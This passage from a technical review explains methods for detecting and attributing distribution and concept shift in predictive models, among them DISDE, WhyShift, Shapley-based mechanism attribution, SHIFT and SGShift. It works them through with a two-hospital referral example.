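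The shortcut can also miss real shifts. Suppose two independent yes/no features are each present in half the cases, and the risk is 0.5 for everyone in the source. In the target, the risk is 0.7 when the features agree and 0.3 when they differ. The risk at each value of either feature, averaged over the other, is still 0.5, so testing each feature separately detects no shift, although the contrast depends on both.

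Checking whether a feature's own distribution has changed does not show whether the feature carries the shift. In the earlier variant where the second hospital only received more referrals, R's distribution changed but the contrast was zero. In the worked example, R is the shifted feature even though half the patients are referred at each hospital. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) built a similar case from COVID-19 test records in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. They kept the numbers of young and older people the same in both domains and set the rate of positive tests at 40% for both groups in the source. In the target they raised it to 80% for the older group and 50% for the young, to imitate a variant that affects older people more. Age was one of the few features whose own distribution did not change. Most of the others changed because more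 people were infected, so an analyst who ranked features by how much their distributions had changed would have put age near the bottom.

### What unlabelled target data cannot reveal

All of this requires outcomes from the target domain, which often arrive late. A bank, for example, learns whether a borrower defaults only years after the loan. Finding the shifted features from the new inputs alone would therefore be useful, and several methods appear to do this.

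*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of drift over time, describes real drift as dependence between the label and time given the features. Testing for this dependence requires features, labels and times together. Unlabelled data can show only whether the features depend on time, that is, whether P(X) changes.

Afrin and Shihab prove that this limit applies to calibration. If nothing restricts how the target's labels depend on its features, no procedure that uses only labelled source data and unlabelled target data can guarantee calibration on the target. The proof has four steps.

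1. Take two targets in which every case has the same features and the same score. In target A, a quarter of the cases are positive. In target B, three-quarters are.
2. The source data are the same in both situations, and so are the unlabelled target data. Any procedure therefore returns the same probability, q, for both targets.
3. Its calibration error is |q − 1/4| on A and |q − 3/4| on B.
4. The points 1/4 and 3/4 are half a unit apart, so the two errors add up to at least 1/2, and at least one of them is 1/4 or more.

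The best choice is q = 1/2, which is wrong by exactly 1/4 on both targets. More unlabelled cases do not help, because the second step holds for any number of them. The 1/4 comes from the rates in the example. With rates of 0 and 1, the same steps give a bound of 1/2. This is the largest bound any example can give, because a constant prediction of 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2.

A target in which all cases are identical is artificial, but the argument applies to any two targets with the same features and different outcomes, such as the two hospitals. P(X) is the same at both, so patient records without lengths of stay can't show whether referred patients' risk has fallen. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that any statistic computed from X alone keeps the same distribution when P(X) does. When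 the paper's evaluation changed only P(Y|X), none of its label-free indicators changed at all. This confirms that the code works as the mathematics requires, but it isn't independent evidence. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), which studies models that rank shares, proves a closely related result. It shows that when only P(Y|X) has changed, no summary of a fixed predictor's per-case error estimates can detect the change better than chance.

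In real shifts, P(X) usually changes as well, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) counts such mixed shifts among those that a monitor can detect without labels. But the monitor is detecting the change in P(X), which is compatible with any P(Y|X), including the old one. Detection therefore gives no information about the concept shift unless one assumes some link between the changes in P(X) and P(Y|X).

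The proposition rules out a guarantee over all possible targets, but success on a particular target is still possible. An analyst who can justify assuming covariate shift and has overlap can calculate target risks from source outcomes. Even with target labels, a monitor that tracks only the model's loss can miss a concept shift, as with the two groups whose opposite changes left the Brier score at 0.25.

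### Sparse joint shift

The most ambitious of the label-free methods makes an assumption strong enough to recover P(Y|X). Chen, Zaharia and Zou call it sparse joint shift. The label and a small set of features, I, may change their joint distribution in any way, but the remaining features must keep their distribution given the label and the features in I:

P_S(X_rest | X_I, Y) = P_T(X_rest | X_I, Y)

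Label shift is the special case in which I is empty. The assumption is equivalent to requiring that the ratio of the target's density to the source's depends only on the label and the features in I. Call that ratio w(x_I, y), so that P_T(x, y) = w(x_I, y) P_S(x, y). Dividing the equation for y = 1 by the one for y = 0 and taking logs gives

target log-odds at x = source log-odds at x + log[w(x_I, 1) / w(x_I, 0)]

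So the contrast in log-odds depends only on features in I, which connects sparse joint shift directly to the definition of A. In the COVID-19 example, the added term multiplies the odds of a positive test by 6 for older people and by 1.5 for young people.

The recovery works because the remaining features carry information about the missing labels. Suppose that, among older people in the source, 60% of positive cases and 10% of negative cases have a fever. If 50% of older people in the target have a fever, the share of positives among them, p, must satisfy 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.5, so p = 0.8. The same calculation for the young, 35% of whom have a fever, gives p = 0.5. If fever were equally common among positives and negatives, the equation would not determine p. Chen and colleagues require a general version of this condition, that the distributions of the remaining features under the different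 labels are linearly independent. It must hold for every candidate set of shifted features, and it can fail when more than half of the features may shift, since there may then be no stable features left to compare.

The SEES algorithm looks for a weight function that depends on few features and makes the reweighted source inputs resemble the target inputs. The version for discrete features tries each candidate set of features, fits the weights by least squares and keeps the set with the best match. It finds the right set with high probability, given enough data, if the shift has the assumed form and the independence condition holds. In the COVID-19 case, it selected age.

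SEES can therefore detect concept shift, but only through its assumed effect on P(X), and unlabelled data cannot confirm that assumption. In the fever example, the young group's 35% fever rate could also arise if the rate of positive tests stayed at 40% and the new variant caused fever in 72.5% of positive cases instead of 60%. The inputs would be the same, but the estimate of 50% positives would be wrong.

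In the two-hospital example, the contrast depends only on R, but the shift is not a sparse joint shift with I = {R}. That would require the share with a chronic illness among referred patients with long stays to remain the same, but it rises from 59% to 67%. Because P(X) has not changed, giving every source case a weight of 1 matches the target inputs exactly, and SEES would find no shift. The sparse joint shift assumption is more natural when the label produces the features, as an infection produces symptoms, than when the features come first, as a referral precedes a stay.

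Choosing I is also difficult. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) points out that label shift satisfies the definition for any set of features, so the definition alone does not single out a set. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) considers the assumption well suited to estimating label frequencies. But where theory does not indicate which features to use, it regards finding them as an open problem and describes the two brute-force searches that Chen and colleagues proposed as questionable in practice.

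### Reweighting without a density ratio

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) reweights the source cases to match chosen statistics of the target inputs, instead of estimating the full density ratio. These statistics are typically the share of cases in each of ten bins for every feature and for the model's prediction. Among the weights that match them, the method uses those closest to equal in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The weight for case i is then proportional to exp(ξ·Φ(X_i)), where Φ(X_i) lists the statistics for that case and ξ is a fitted vector. The model's loss on the weighted cases estimates its loss in the target.

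Like ordinary importance weights, these weights depend only on the features, so in this form the method cannot represent concept shift. The estimated loss at the second hospital would equal the loss at the first.

Amoukou and colleagues include in their error bound the combined source and target error of the best single model for both domains, rather than assuming covariate shift outright. If the same features go with a negative label in the source and a positive one in the target, any classifier gets one of the domains wrong, and the bound is useless. They state that no reweighting method, including theirs, can be expected to work in this case.

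To name features, they must also assume that the shift is sparse. They reweight the source to match one candidate set of features at a time, then choose the smallest set whose match is within 5% of the best. If the search also includes the label, it can cover concept shift, but only under the sparse joint shift assumption and with the same risks as SEES.

### Attributions and mean predictions

Other methods track how a fixed model responds to new inputs. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) uses SHAP values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction into contributions from each feature. The method computes these values for held-out source cases and for unlabelled new cases, then trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier can't do so. When it can, its coefficients show which features' contributions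 have changed.

Monitoring attributions can catch changes in the inputs that simpler checks miss. In one of their experiments, the outcome was the product of two features plus noise, and the correlation between the features rose from 0 to 0.2. Tests on each feature separately found no difference in 50,000 samples (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), but tests on each feature's SHAP values found very strong evidence of one. Attributions can also change when the distribution of predictions does not, for instance if two features with equal weight in a sum swap ranges. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) repeats that example to argue for monitoring attributions as well as predictions. A change in a feature that the model ignores does not cause a false alarm, because that feature's attribution stays at zero.

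None of this detects concept shift. A SHAP value is a function of the source model and the inputs, so its distribution cannot change if P(X) does not. At the second hospital the classifier's AUROC would be 0.5. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge the known impossibility results and do not claim to overcome them. (Lyu and colleagues later adapted the idea by comparing the SHAP values of two models, one trained in each domain. That version can respond to concept shift, but training the second model takes target labels.)

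*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that divides cases into subgroups with a decision tree and attributes a change in a model's mean prediction to shifts in the subgroups' proportions. For a breast-cancer model, the mean predicted probability of malignancy was about 25 percentage points lower for later cases than for those from January 1989. The method attributed most of this drop to a larger share of cases with low values of a feature describing the nucleoli of the cells. Labels are needed to determine whether malignancy itself became rarer by the same amount.

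ShapShift cannot detect concept shift either, but it does explain changes in the mean prediction. The gap between the mean prediction and the mean label is a lower bound on calibration error. At the second hospital, ShapShift would have nothing to explain, because the mean prediction stays the same and only the long-stay rate changes.

### Feature-shift localisation

The phrase "shifted feature" has another meaning in work on corrupted data. In *Feature Shift Detection*, Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021) consider a network of sensors, some of which an attacker controls. The attacker can replay a sensor's readings from yesterday so that their distribution looks normal, but cannot make them fit today's readings from the other sensors. Kulinski et al. therefore test whether each feature's distribution given all the other features has changed. To do this quickly, they fit a model of the joint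 density and compare the gradient of its logarithm between the two datasets, which gives a test statistic for every feature at once.

Later methods have the same goal. *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) describes DataFix, which trains a classifier to tell the two datasets apart, removes the features that help it most, and repeats. *Feature Shift Localization Network* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2025) replaces this loop with FSL-Net, a neural network trained on many datasets with simulated corruption. The paper defines the shifted features as the smallest set whose removal makes the joint distribution of the remaining features the same in both datasets. By that definition, the two hospitals have no shifted features, because their input distributions are already identical.

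Barrabés and colleagues note that the label could be included as an extra column. This would require labels from the target, and it still would not identify referral. When the data consist of R, C and Y, removing Y alone makes the two hospitals match, while removing R or C alone does not. The smallest set is therefore {Y}, which shows only that the label's relationship to something has changed. With enough data, the conditional test of Kulinski and colleagues would instead err by flagging all three columns, because the distribution of each given the other two differs between the hospitals.

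Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, describe a shift as a map that moves source points to where the target points lie, and prefer maps that change few columns. They do not distinguish features from the label, and they note that without further assumptions many maps explain the same shift. Their sparse version picks the columns whose means differ most. If applied to R, C and Y with a limit of one column, it would also pick Y, because R and C each have the same mean at both hospitals.

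## Methods that divide a performance drop among shifts, regions and variables

Once outcomes from the target domain are available, an analyst can compare the model's performance in the two domains and look for the source of the difference. The coarsest methods divide the difference between covariate shift and concept shift. Finer methods trace it to a kind of patient or a variable. Most of these methods analyze the model's loss rather than the conditional contrast, and the loss can change very little even when the predicted probabilities become badly wrong.

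In the two-hospital example, suppose the model predicts a long stay whenever its score is above 0.5, so only referred patients with a chronic illness get that prediction. Its accuracy is 71.1% at the first hospital and 70.2% at the second, while its calibration error rises from zero to 0.168. Among referred patients with a chronic illness, accuracy falls from 73% to 38%. Among referred patients without one, it rises from 50% to 82%, because the model predicts a short stay for them at both hospitals and their risk of a long stay is lower at the second. A method that explains the average drop in accuracy therefore has less than one percentage point to explain. The Brier score changes more, from 0.187 to 0.228, but the whole rise comes from the chronically ill patients. The other referred patients add nothing to it, even though their predictions are now 32 percentage points too high, because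 the model gives them a forecast of 0.5, which scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

### DISDE: covariate shift or concept shift

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a method called DISDE (Distribution Shift Decomposition). Let L_S(x) be the model's expected loss on cases with features x under the source's P(Y|X), and L_T(x) the same under the target's. The drop to explain is E_T[L_T(X)] − E_S[L_S(X)]. Isolating concept shift means comparing L_T with L_S over the same mix of cases, which must contain only feature values that occur in both domains. DISDE uses a shared distribution for this purpose. With p(x) and q(x) as the source and target densities of the features, its density is

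s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is small wherever either p or q is small, so it concentrates on cases that are common in both domains. Writing E_sh for an average over it, the drop splits into three terms:

E_T[L_T] − E_S[L_S] = (E_sh[L_S] − E_S[L_S]) + (E_sh[L_T] − E_sh[L_S]) + (E_T[L_T] − E_sh[L_T])

The middle term measures the concept shift, because the patients stay the same and only the relationship between features and outcome changes. The first term is large when the target has more of the cases the model already found difficult in the source. The last term is large when the model does badly on cases that are common in the target but rare or absent in the source.

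DISDE cannot sample from the shared distribution directly, so it reweights the source and target samples to imitate it. The analyst trains a classifier to predict from the features alone which domain a case came from. With equal numbers of cases from each domain, the classifier's output estimates c(x) = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). Dividing s(x) by p(x) then gives each source case a weight proportional to c(x), and dividing by q(x) gives each target case a weight proportional to 1 − c(x). A case therefore counts for more if it could easily have come from the other domain. If the target supplies a fraction α of the pooled cases, both weights must be divided by (1 − α)c(x) + α(1 − c(x)), where c(x) is now the output of the classifier trained on that pool. Unlike the ordinary ratio q(x)/p(x), these weights do not become extremely large where the source has few cases. Training the classifier requires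 no outcomes, and DISDE uses the target labels only to estimate average losses, so it can work with a target sample too small for training a new model.

Suppose the second hospital differs in both of the ways considered earlier. It receives 90% of its patients by referral instead of 50%, and referral adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a long stay instead of 2. The classifier's output is 0.643 for referred patients and 0.167 for the rest. After weighting, each hospital's sample is 79% referred. The model's mean Brier score, for each combination of patients and relationship, is:

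| Patients | First hospital's relationship | Second hospital's relationship |
|---|---|---|
| 50% referred (first hospital) | 0.1871 | 0.2279 |
| 79% referred (shared distribution) | 0.2084 | 0.2732 |
| 90% referred (second hospital) | 0.2161 | 0.2896 |

DISDE's path goes from the top left to the bottom right and changes columns in the middle row. The three terms are about 0.021, 0.065 and 0.016, and the second, concept shift, accounts for 63% of the increase. It would account for 40% if the path changed columns in the top row and 72% if it did so in the bottom row. Other shared distributions are possible, such as one proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x). Cai and colleagues report that their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to this choice.

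Their experiments with US census data test DISDE on a performance drop with a known cause. A model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left education out of the features, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated, so P(Y|X) differed for the same reason as with the unrecorded referrals. DISDE attributed a substantial part of the drop to concept shift. A model trained on West Virginia data with education included was 70% accurate in Maryland.

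In another experiment, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under and the target was the general population. DISDE attributed most of the drop to the last term, which covers cases rarely seen in training. When the training data included older people but still had too many young people, DISDE attributed more of the drop to the term for familiar but difficult cases. This suggested reweighting the existing data, which raised accuracy in the target from 69% to 80%. These experiments each have one dominant cause, so they provide little evidence of how well the split works when several causes interact.

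The last term can also include loss caused by concept shift, because DISDE calculates it with the target's relationship but counts it as covariate shift. If risk has changed only for patients whom the source hospital hardly ever saw, the resulting loss appears in this term and not in the middle one. No method could do much better without overlap, but a small middle term shows only that concept shift caused little loss among the kinds of patients found in both domains.

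DISDE can also replace X with any summary Z of the data, such as a subset of the features, the label itself, or a neural network's internal representation. Cai and colleagues used internal representations to study DANN, which trains a network so that its representations of source and target images are hard to tell apart. On satellite images, DANN reduced the loss from shifts in the representation, but the loss from a change in the label given the representation was much larger than with ordinary training, and DANN did no better overall.

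DISDE provides confidence intervals, which matter when target labels are few. The theory behind them assumes that every kind of case has a reasonable chance of coming from either domain, and that the domain classifier smooths the data less than would be best for prediction. Cai and colleagues know of no reliable automatic way to tune the classifier.

Some practitioners make the coarse split by elimination. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) concerns credit scores whose KS statistic, a measure of how well they separate defaulters from other borrowers, has fallen too far. It tests whether a change in the composition of the borrowers explains the fall, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to degradation of the model itself, consistent with concept drift. That remainder also includes any errors from the earlier steps. If the weights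 are inaccurate, or the old data lack some kinds of borrower, the analyst will blame concept drift that may not have happened.

### The WhyShift region finder

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues attributed most of the large accuracy drops in their tabular datasets to concept shift. Since measuring the size of concept shift does not show which cases it affects, they also proposed an algorithm to find the affected regions of the data. They named their collection of datasets WhyShift, and later papers use that name for the algorithm too. The algorithm has five steps.

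1. Train a domain classifier on the features, as in DISDE.
2. Use its output to weight the source and target samples to the shared distribution.
3. Fit one prediction model to the weighted source sample and another to the weighted target sample. Liu and colleagues use XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, for both.
4. Pool the two samples, keep the weights, and fit a single shallow decision tree to the absolute difference between the two models' predictions.
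5. Read off the leaves in which the tree's value is above a chosen threshold. Each leaf is a region defined by a few conditions on the features.

The weighting in the second step fits both models mainly to the kinds of patients found in both domains. Without it, the models could differ merely because each had to extrapolate to patients from the other domain.

With exact models of the two hospitals, the difference between their predictions would be zero for patients who were not referred and more than 0.3 for those who were. The tree would therefore split on referral first and return "referred patients". Unlike a loss, this difference shows the change for patients with a score of 0.5.

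Liu and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained the model on 20,000 people in California and used it in Puerto Rico. The region with a large difference consisted of college-educated people in business and educational jobs, and the researchers used this region to choose where to collect more target data. They describe this as a heuristic illustration rather than a rigorous analysis.

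Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the change, which can hide the features involved. In the earlier example, where risk rises if two features agree and falls if they differ, the absolute difference is always 0.2, so the tree has nothing to split on and returns one region containing everybody. This result is correct, since the relationship has changed for everybody, but it doesn't identify either feature.

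Lyu and colleagues object to the subtraction itself. The fitted models equal the true risks plus errors, so their difference is

f_T(x) − f_S(x) = [μ_T(x) − μ_S(x)] + [e_T(x) − e_S(x)]

The first bracket may depend on a single feature while the second depends on many. The difference between two noisy models therefore may not depend on the same features as the true contrast, even if each model predicts reasonably well.

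An extreme case makes the objection concrete. Suppose the second hospital (with half its patients referred, as in the original example) has so few labelled patients that its fitted model gives everyone the average risk, 0.237. The first hospital's model is exact. In log-odds, the difference between them is

−1.17 − (−2 + 2R + C) = 0.83 − 2R − C

This is the source model with its signs reversed, so it contains every feature the source model uses. Chronic illness looks like a shifted feature, although its effect is the same at both hospitals. A less extreme target model would shrink the effects only partway toward zero, but the error would have the same form. The problem is worst with few target labels, which is also when people most want a diagnosis. More labels help, and so would making the two models' errors more similar, for instance by training them on samples of equal size, but neither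 guarantees that the errors cancel.

### Shapley values for causal mechanisms

Dividing a drop among variables that act together requires a rule for how much of it to assign to each. A common rule is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. In a cooperative game, several players jointly produce a total value, and a function v gives the value that any subset of them, called a coalition, would produce alone. A player's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins the players before it, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. The Shapley values always sum to the total.

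*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses causal mechanisms as the players. The method requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The mechanism of a variable is its distribution given its direct causes. For the two hospitals, the graph has arrows from R and C to Y, and the mechanisms are P(R), P(C) and P(Y|R,C). A coalition's value is the change in the model's mean loss when its mechanisms switch to their target versions and the others keep their source versions.

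Return to the second hospital with 90% referrals, where the mechanisms of R and Y have both changed. P(C) has not changed, so its Shapley value is zero, and that leaves two players. The corners of the table of Brier scores give the coalition values:

- v(neither) = 0
- v(R) = 0.2161 − 0.1871 = 0.0290
- v(Y) = 0.2279 − 0.1871 = 0.0408
- v(R and Y) = 0.2896 − 0.1871 = 0.1025

R adds 0.0290 if it joins first and 0.1025 − 0.0408 = 0.0617 if it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.0453. Y adds 0.0408 if it joins first and 0.1025 − 0.0290 = 0.0735 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.0572. Concept shift, represented by Y, therefore accounts for 56% of the total increase of 0.1025, compared with 63% under DISDE.

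Together the changes cost 0.0327 more than the sum of what each would cost alone, because the influx of referrals brings in more of the patients for whom the model has become wrong. The Shapley rule splits this extra cost equally. That is fair in the sense of the theory, but it can assign blame to a change that would have been harmless by itself. Zhang and colleagues derive the shares for a single feature X with Y = θX plus noise, a model that predicts φX, and squared error as the loss. The mean of X moves from μ₁ to μ₂ and θ from θ₁ to θ₂, and the share of the change in X is

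½(μ₂² − μ₁²)[(θ₂ − φ)² + (θ₁ − φ)²]

If the model is exactly right in the source, so that φ = θ₁, changing X alone would not change the loss. X still gets a share of ½(μ₂² − μ₁²)(θ₂ − θ₁)², which is negative if the new mean is closer to zero. An analyst who reads this share as "loss due to covariate shift" may collect more source data that won't help.

No hospital has the first one's referrals and the second one's outcomes, so the method estimates each coalition's value by applying importance weights to source cases. Each weight is the product of the target-to-source probability ratios for the mechanisms in the coalition. To estimate the ratio for a variable's mechanism, one classifier predicts the domain from the variable and its causes, and another predicts it from the causes alone. Unlike the weights in ordinary importance weighting, these can include the label's mechanism, so they can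 represent concept shift. However, they require target labels, and for each mechanism the source must contain every kind of case that the target does. Zhang and colleagues noticed some variance in the estimated weights.

The researchers tested the method on intensive-care records, using a model trained on patients in the US Midwest to predict death and a target sample of 250 patients from the South. They based the causal graph on Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara's earlier analysis of the same database. They removed some of the older patients from the source data so that one cause of the performance drop was known. The Brier score rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. This shows that the method detects the age shift they had introduced, but not that 29.5% is the right share, since nobody knows the true shares of the other mechanisms.

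The method depends heavily on the graph. Zhang and colleagues compare a case where X causes Y and the mean of X changes with one where Y causes X and the mean of Y changes. A linear model's squared error can rise by the same amount in both, but the change in X is responsible in the first case and the change in Y in the second. The second case is a label shift, but an analyst who assumed the first graph would report changes in both P(X) and P(Y|X). The method also assumes that the analyst has data on every variable in the graph. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) also proposes looking for changed mechanisms, but it allows for hidden causes when interpreting the results. If a variable shifts while its direct causes stay stable, its own mechanism has changed, perhaps because of a factor missing from the map.

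### Partial shifts

The method in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) does not need the full graph. The analyst only has to divide the features into baseline variables W, such as age and sex, and the remaining covariates Z, such as diagnosis codes. The joint distribution is then P(W) P(Z|W) P(Y|W,Z), and the method switches these factors from source to target in that order. The resulting changes in loss are a baseline term, a conditional covariate term and a conditional outcome term, the last of which is the concept shift. This path changes columns in the bottom row of the table of Brier scores, so the method attributes 0.0735 of the 0.1025, or 72%, to concept shift, the highest of the three figures for the same two hospitals.

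The method then divides the covariate and outcome terms among the variables in Z. This requires a partial shift, a hypothetical change that involves only a chosen subset of variables, Z_s. For covariates, the variables in Z_s get their target distribution given W, and the rest keep their source distribution given Z_s and W. This amounts to assuming that the rest are effects of Z_s rather than causes. For outcomes, the partial shift replaces the source risk with

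P_T(Y=1 | W, Z_s, μ_S(X))

This is the target frequency of the outcome among cases with the same values of the baseline variables W and of Z_s, and the same source risk. The formula must condition on the source risk as well as on W and Z_s. Otherwise, it would average over the other features, and the risks would appear to change even if the two domains had identical relationships.

A subset's value is the share of the variation in loss changes that its partial shift explains. Let D(x) = L_T(x) − L_S(x), and let D_s(x) be the corresponding change under the partial shift. Then

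v(s) = 1 − E_T[(D_s(X) − D(X))²] / E_T[D(X)²]

This works like the R² of a regression. Even the empty subset can have a positive value, because adjusting the old risk alone (recalibration) may explain much of the change. For example, recalibration might explain 20% of the change by itself, 80% with income added, 30% with education added instead, and 100% with both. Income's Shapley value is then the average of 0.8 − 0.2 and 1 − 0.3, which is 0.65. Education's is the average of 0.3 − 0.2 and 1 − 0.8, which is 0.15. The remaining 0.2 is due to recalibration.

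In the two-hospital example, this definition wrongly gives referral a Shapley value of zero. Each of the four scores belongs to one kind of patient, so the source risk already determines whether a patient was referred, and the empty subset explains everything. Nobody would normally fit this "recalibration", since it maps 0.5 to 0.182 but leaves 0.269 unchanged, which reverses their order. With dozens of features, one score contains much less information about any single feature, but the definition can still understate a feature that dominates the old model's predictions.

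The feature whose relationship with the outcome changes most is not always the one that best explains a loss in performance. Feng and colleagues simulated outcomes from a logistic model in which the coefficient of one feature, Z₁, changed from 0.4 to −0.4 and that of another, Z₂, from 2 to 0.8. Z₂ had the larger change in log-odds, and a regression with domain interactions identified it. The hierarchical method ranked Z₁ first because its change did more to explain where the model's accuracy had changed. An analyst who wants to know how the relationship differs would choose the regression's ranking, and one who wants to recover accuracy with a single adjustment might choose the hierarchical method's, though neither ranking measures calibration error.

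The first real case for the hierarchical method was a model of hospital readmission, trained on general patients and used for patients with heart failure. Accuracy fell from 70% to 53%, and the method attributed the drop mainly to covariate shift. Nearly every variable's mean differed significantly between the two groups, but the method gave the largest shares to two diagnosis codes, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance-use disorders in remission. With 3,750 patients in each domain, the confidence intervals were too wide to tell which of the two mattered more.

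### SHIFT: testing subgroups, then explanations

These attributions to variables all summarize the whole target population. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, instead look for subgroups in which the model has become much worse. Their method, SHIFT, runs hypothesis tests in two stages. The analyst first sets a minimum subgroup size, ε, and a tolerated decline, τ.

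The first stage tests covariate shift and concept shift separately. For concept shift, the null hypothesis is that no subgroup A of at least the minimum size suffers a decline larger than τ:

E_T[L_T(X) − L_S(X) | X in A] ≤ τ for every A

SHIFT splits the data because there are infinitely many subgroups to try. On one part, it fits models of the two losses and selects as its candidate subgroup the cases where the estimated increase is above τ. On the other part, it tests whether the model's loss in that subgroup has increased by more than τ. Using fresh data for the test prevents the search from producing false alarms. At the second hospital, with accuracy as the measure, the candidate would be referred patients with a chronic illness, for whom accuracy fell from 73% to 38%. This fall is not apparent in the overall average. The first stage would not flag the other referred patients, because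 the model's accuracy improved for them.

If the first stage finds a decline, the second looks for an explanation that involves few variables. The candidates are partial shifts like those of Feng and colleagues, each limited to one variable or group of variables. For each candidate, the null hypothesis is now that it explains the decline, to within τ, in every sufficiently large subgroup. SHIFT rejects candidates that fail this test and lists the rest as possible explanations.

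Here a significant result removes a variable from the list instead of adding it. Variables stay on the list when the data have not ruled them out, so a small sample produces a longer list. If a true explanation is among the candidates and the sample is large, testing at the 5% significance level wrongly excludes that explanation at most about 5% of the time. There is no similar limit on the number of wrong variables that remain. In the example of the two hospitals, chronic illness and the old score together reveal who was referred, so a shift limited to chronic illness would explain the decline just as well as one limited to referral, and both would be on the list.

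In a simulation with 8,000 cases per domain and a concept shift confined to one subgroup, SHIFT's first stage detected the shift in 56% of runs, compared with 26% for a kernel-based independence test, a standard way to look for any change. In another simulation, the effect of one feature changed substantially and that of a second only slightly. SHIFT flagged only the first, as its tolerance for small changes is meant to ensure.

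Singh and colleagues also tested a readmission model moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital. Average accuracy fell by 6.1%, but in a subgroup with about 42% of the target patients it fell by 15.4%. The number of emergency-department visits was the leading explanation for both covariate shift and concept shift. This led them to suspect that the variable's definition had changed, and they found that the two hospitals had extracted the count differently, so the patients themselves may not have differed in how often they visited.

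### How the methods compare

| Method | Use of target labels | Structure assumed in advance | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISDE | Average losses | None beyond overlap | Three numbers that sum to the drop |
| WhyShift region finder | Training a target model | None beyond overlap | Regions with a large difference in predicted risk |
| Zhang and colleagues | Weights for the label's mechanism | Complete causal graph, all its variables recorded | A share of the drop for each mechanism |
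| Feng and colleagues | Average losses and models of how they vary | Division into baseline and other variables; form of the partial shifts | Three terms, then a share of the explained variation for each variable |
| SHIFT | Models of the losses, and separate data for the tests | Form of the candidate shifts, which it tests | A subgroup, then a list of variables not ruled out |

All of these methods need target labels. DISDE needs the fewest for a given precision because it estimates only averages. Singh and colleagues criticise the approach of Feng and colleagues for requiring unrealistically large datasets. They argue that a yes/no test is easier than estimating a share for every variable, which is plausible, but their case studies do not show that it needs less data. Those studies used 6,515 and 12,000 target cases, compared with 3,750 and 6,000 in the studies by Feng and colleagues.

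Bewley and colleagues sort the earlier methods by their assumptions: Zhang and colleagues' method needs a causal graph, Feng and colleagues' needs only a partition of the features, and DISDE needs even less. Even under weaker assumptions, the answer depends on the analyst's choices. For example, results differ across three of the papers in which a model trained on census data from Nebraska predicts who has public health insurance in Louisiana. Liu and colleagues, using DISDE, attributed 62% of a drop of 16.5 percentage points to concept shift. Feng and colleagues also found that the outcome term was the main cause of their model's drop, from 84% to 66%, and that income had by far the largest share of it. They suggested that differences in the cost of living were the reason. Singh and colleagues, using SHIFT, found that both covariate shift and concept shift had harmed subgroups, and that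 shifts in demographic variables could explain both. They also ran TE-VIM on their data, and it flagged only variables related to employment.

Some disagreement is expected because the models and samples differed. Feng and colleagues also included sex, age and race among the baseline variables, which their method gives no share of the outcome term, so demographics could not have ranked first whatever the data.

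## A method that learns a sparse correction to the old model

Lyu and colleagues propose SGShift, a method that keeps the source model unchanged and uses the labelled target cases only to learn how that model's predictions need to change. This avoids subtracting one fitted model from another. The features in the learned correction are the candidate shifted features, and adding the correction to the source model's prediction gives a model for the target domain.

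### The correction and its penalty

Let h_S(x) be the source model's prediction on the chosen scale, here the log-odds. SGShift assumes that

g(E_T[Y | X]) = h_S(X) + φ(X)·δ

Here φ(X) is a list of K numbers computed from the features, called a basis, and δ holds one coefficient for each. By default, the basis is the features, each standardised to mean zero and standard deviation one. The old prediction enters as an offset, a term whose coefficient stays fixed at one. That prediction can come from any model, such as a logistic regression or boosted trees, and a hospital that received the model without its training data can still use the basic method.

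SGShift then chooses the δ that minimises

(1/n_T) Σ ℓ(h_S(X_i) + φ(X_i)·δ, Y_i) + λ Σ |δ_k|

The first sum runs over the n_T labelled target cases, and ℓ is log loss for a yes/no label. The second is an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the absolute value of each coefficient.

This penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero. Moving a coefficient away from zero adds λ per unit to the penalty, however small the move, so it helps only if it reduces the average loss faster than that. For log loss, the rate of reduction at zero is the absolute value of the average of (prediction − outcome) × φ_k, and a coefficient stays at zero whenever this rate is no larger than λ. A penalty on squared coefficients barely grows near zero, so it would shrink all the coefficients but set hardly any to zero.

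In the two-hospital example, the true correction in log-odds is −1.5 for R (referral) and 0 for C (chronic illness). With both features coded as 0 or 1 and unlimited target data, the average of (prediction − outcome) × φ_k before any correction is 0.168 for R and 0.088 for C. C's average is not zero because half of the referred patients, whose predictions are too high, are also chronically ill. If λ is above 0.168, both coefficients stay at zero. Below that, R's coefficient becomes negative, which lowers the predictions for referred patients and therefore C's average. C's average stays below λ as λ decreases toward zero, so the method never selects C.

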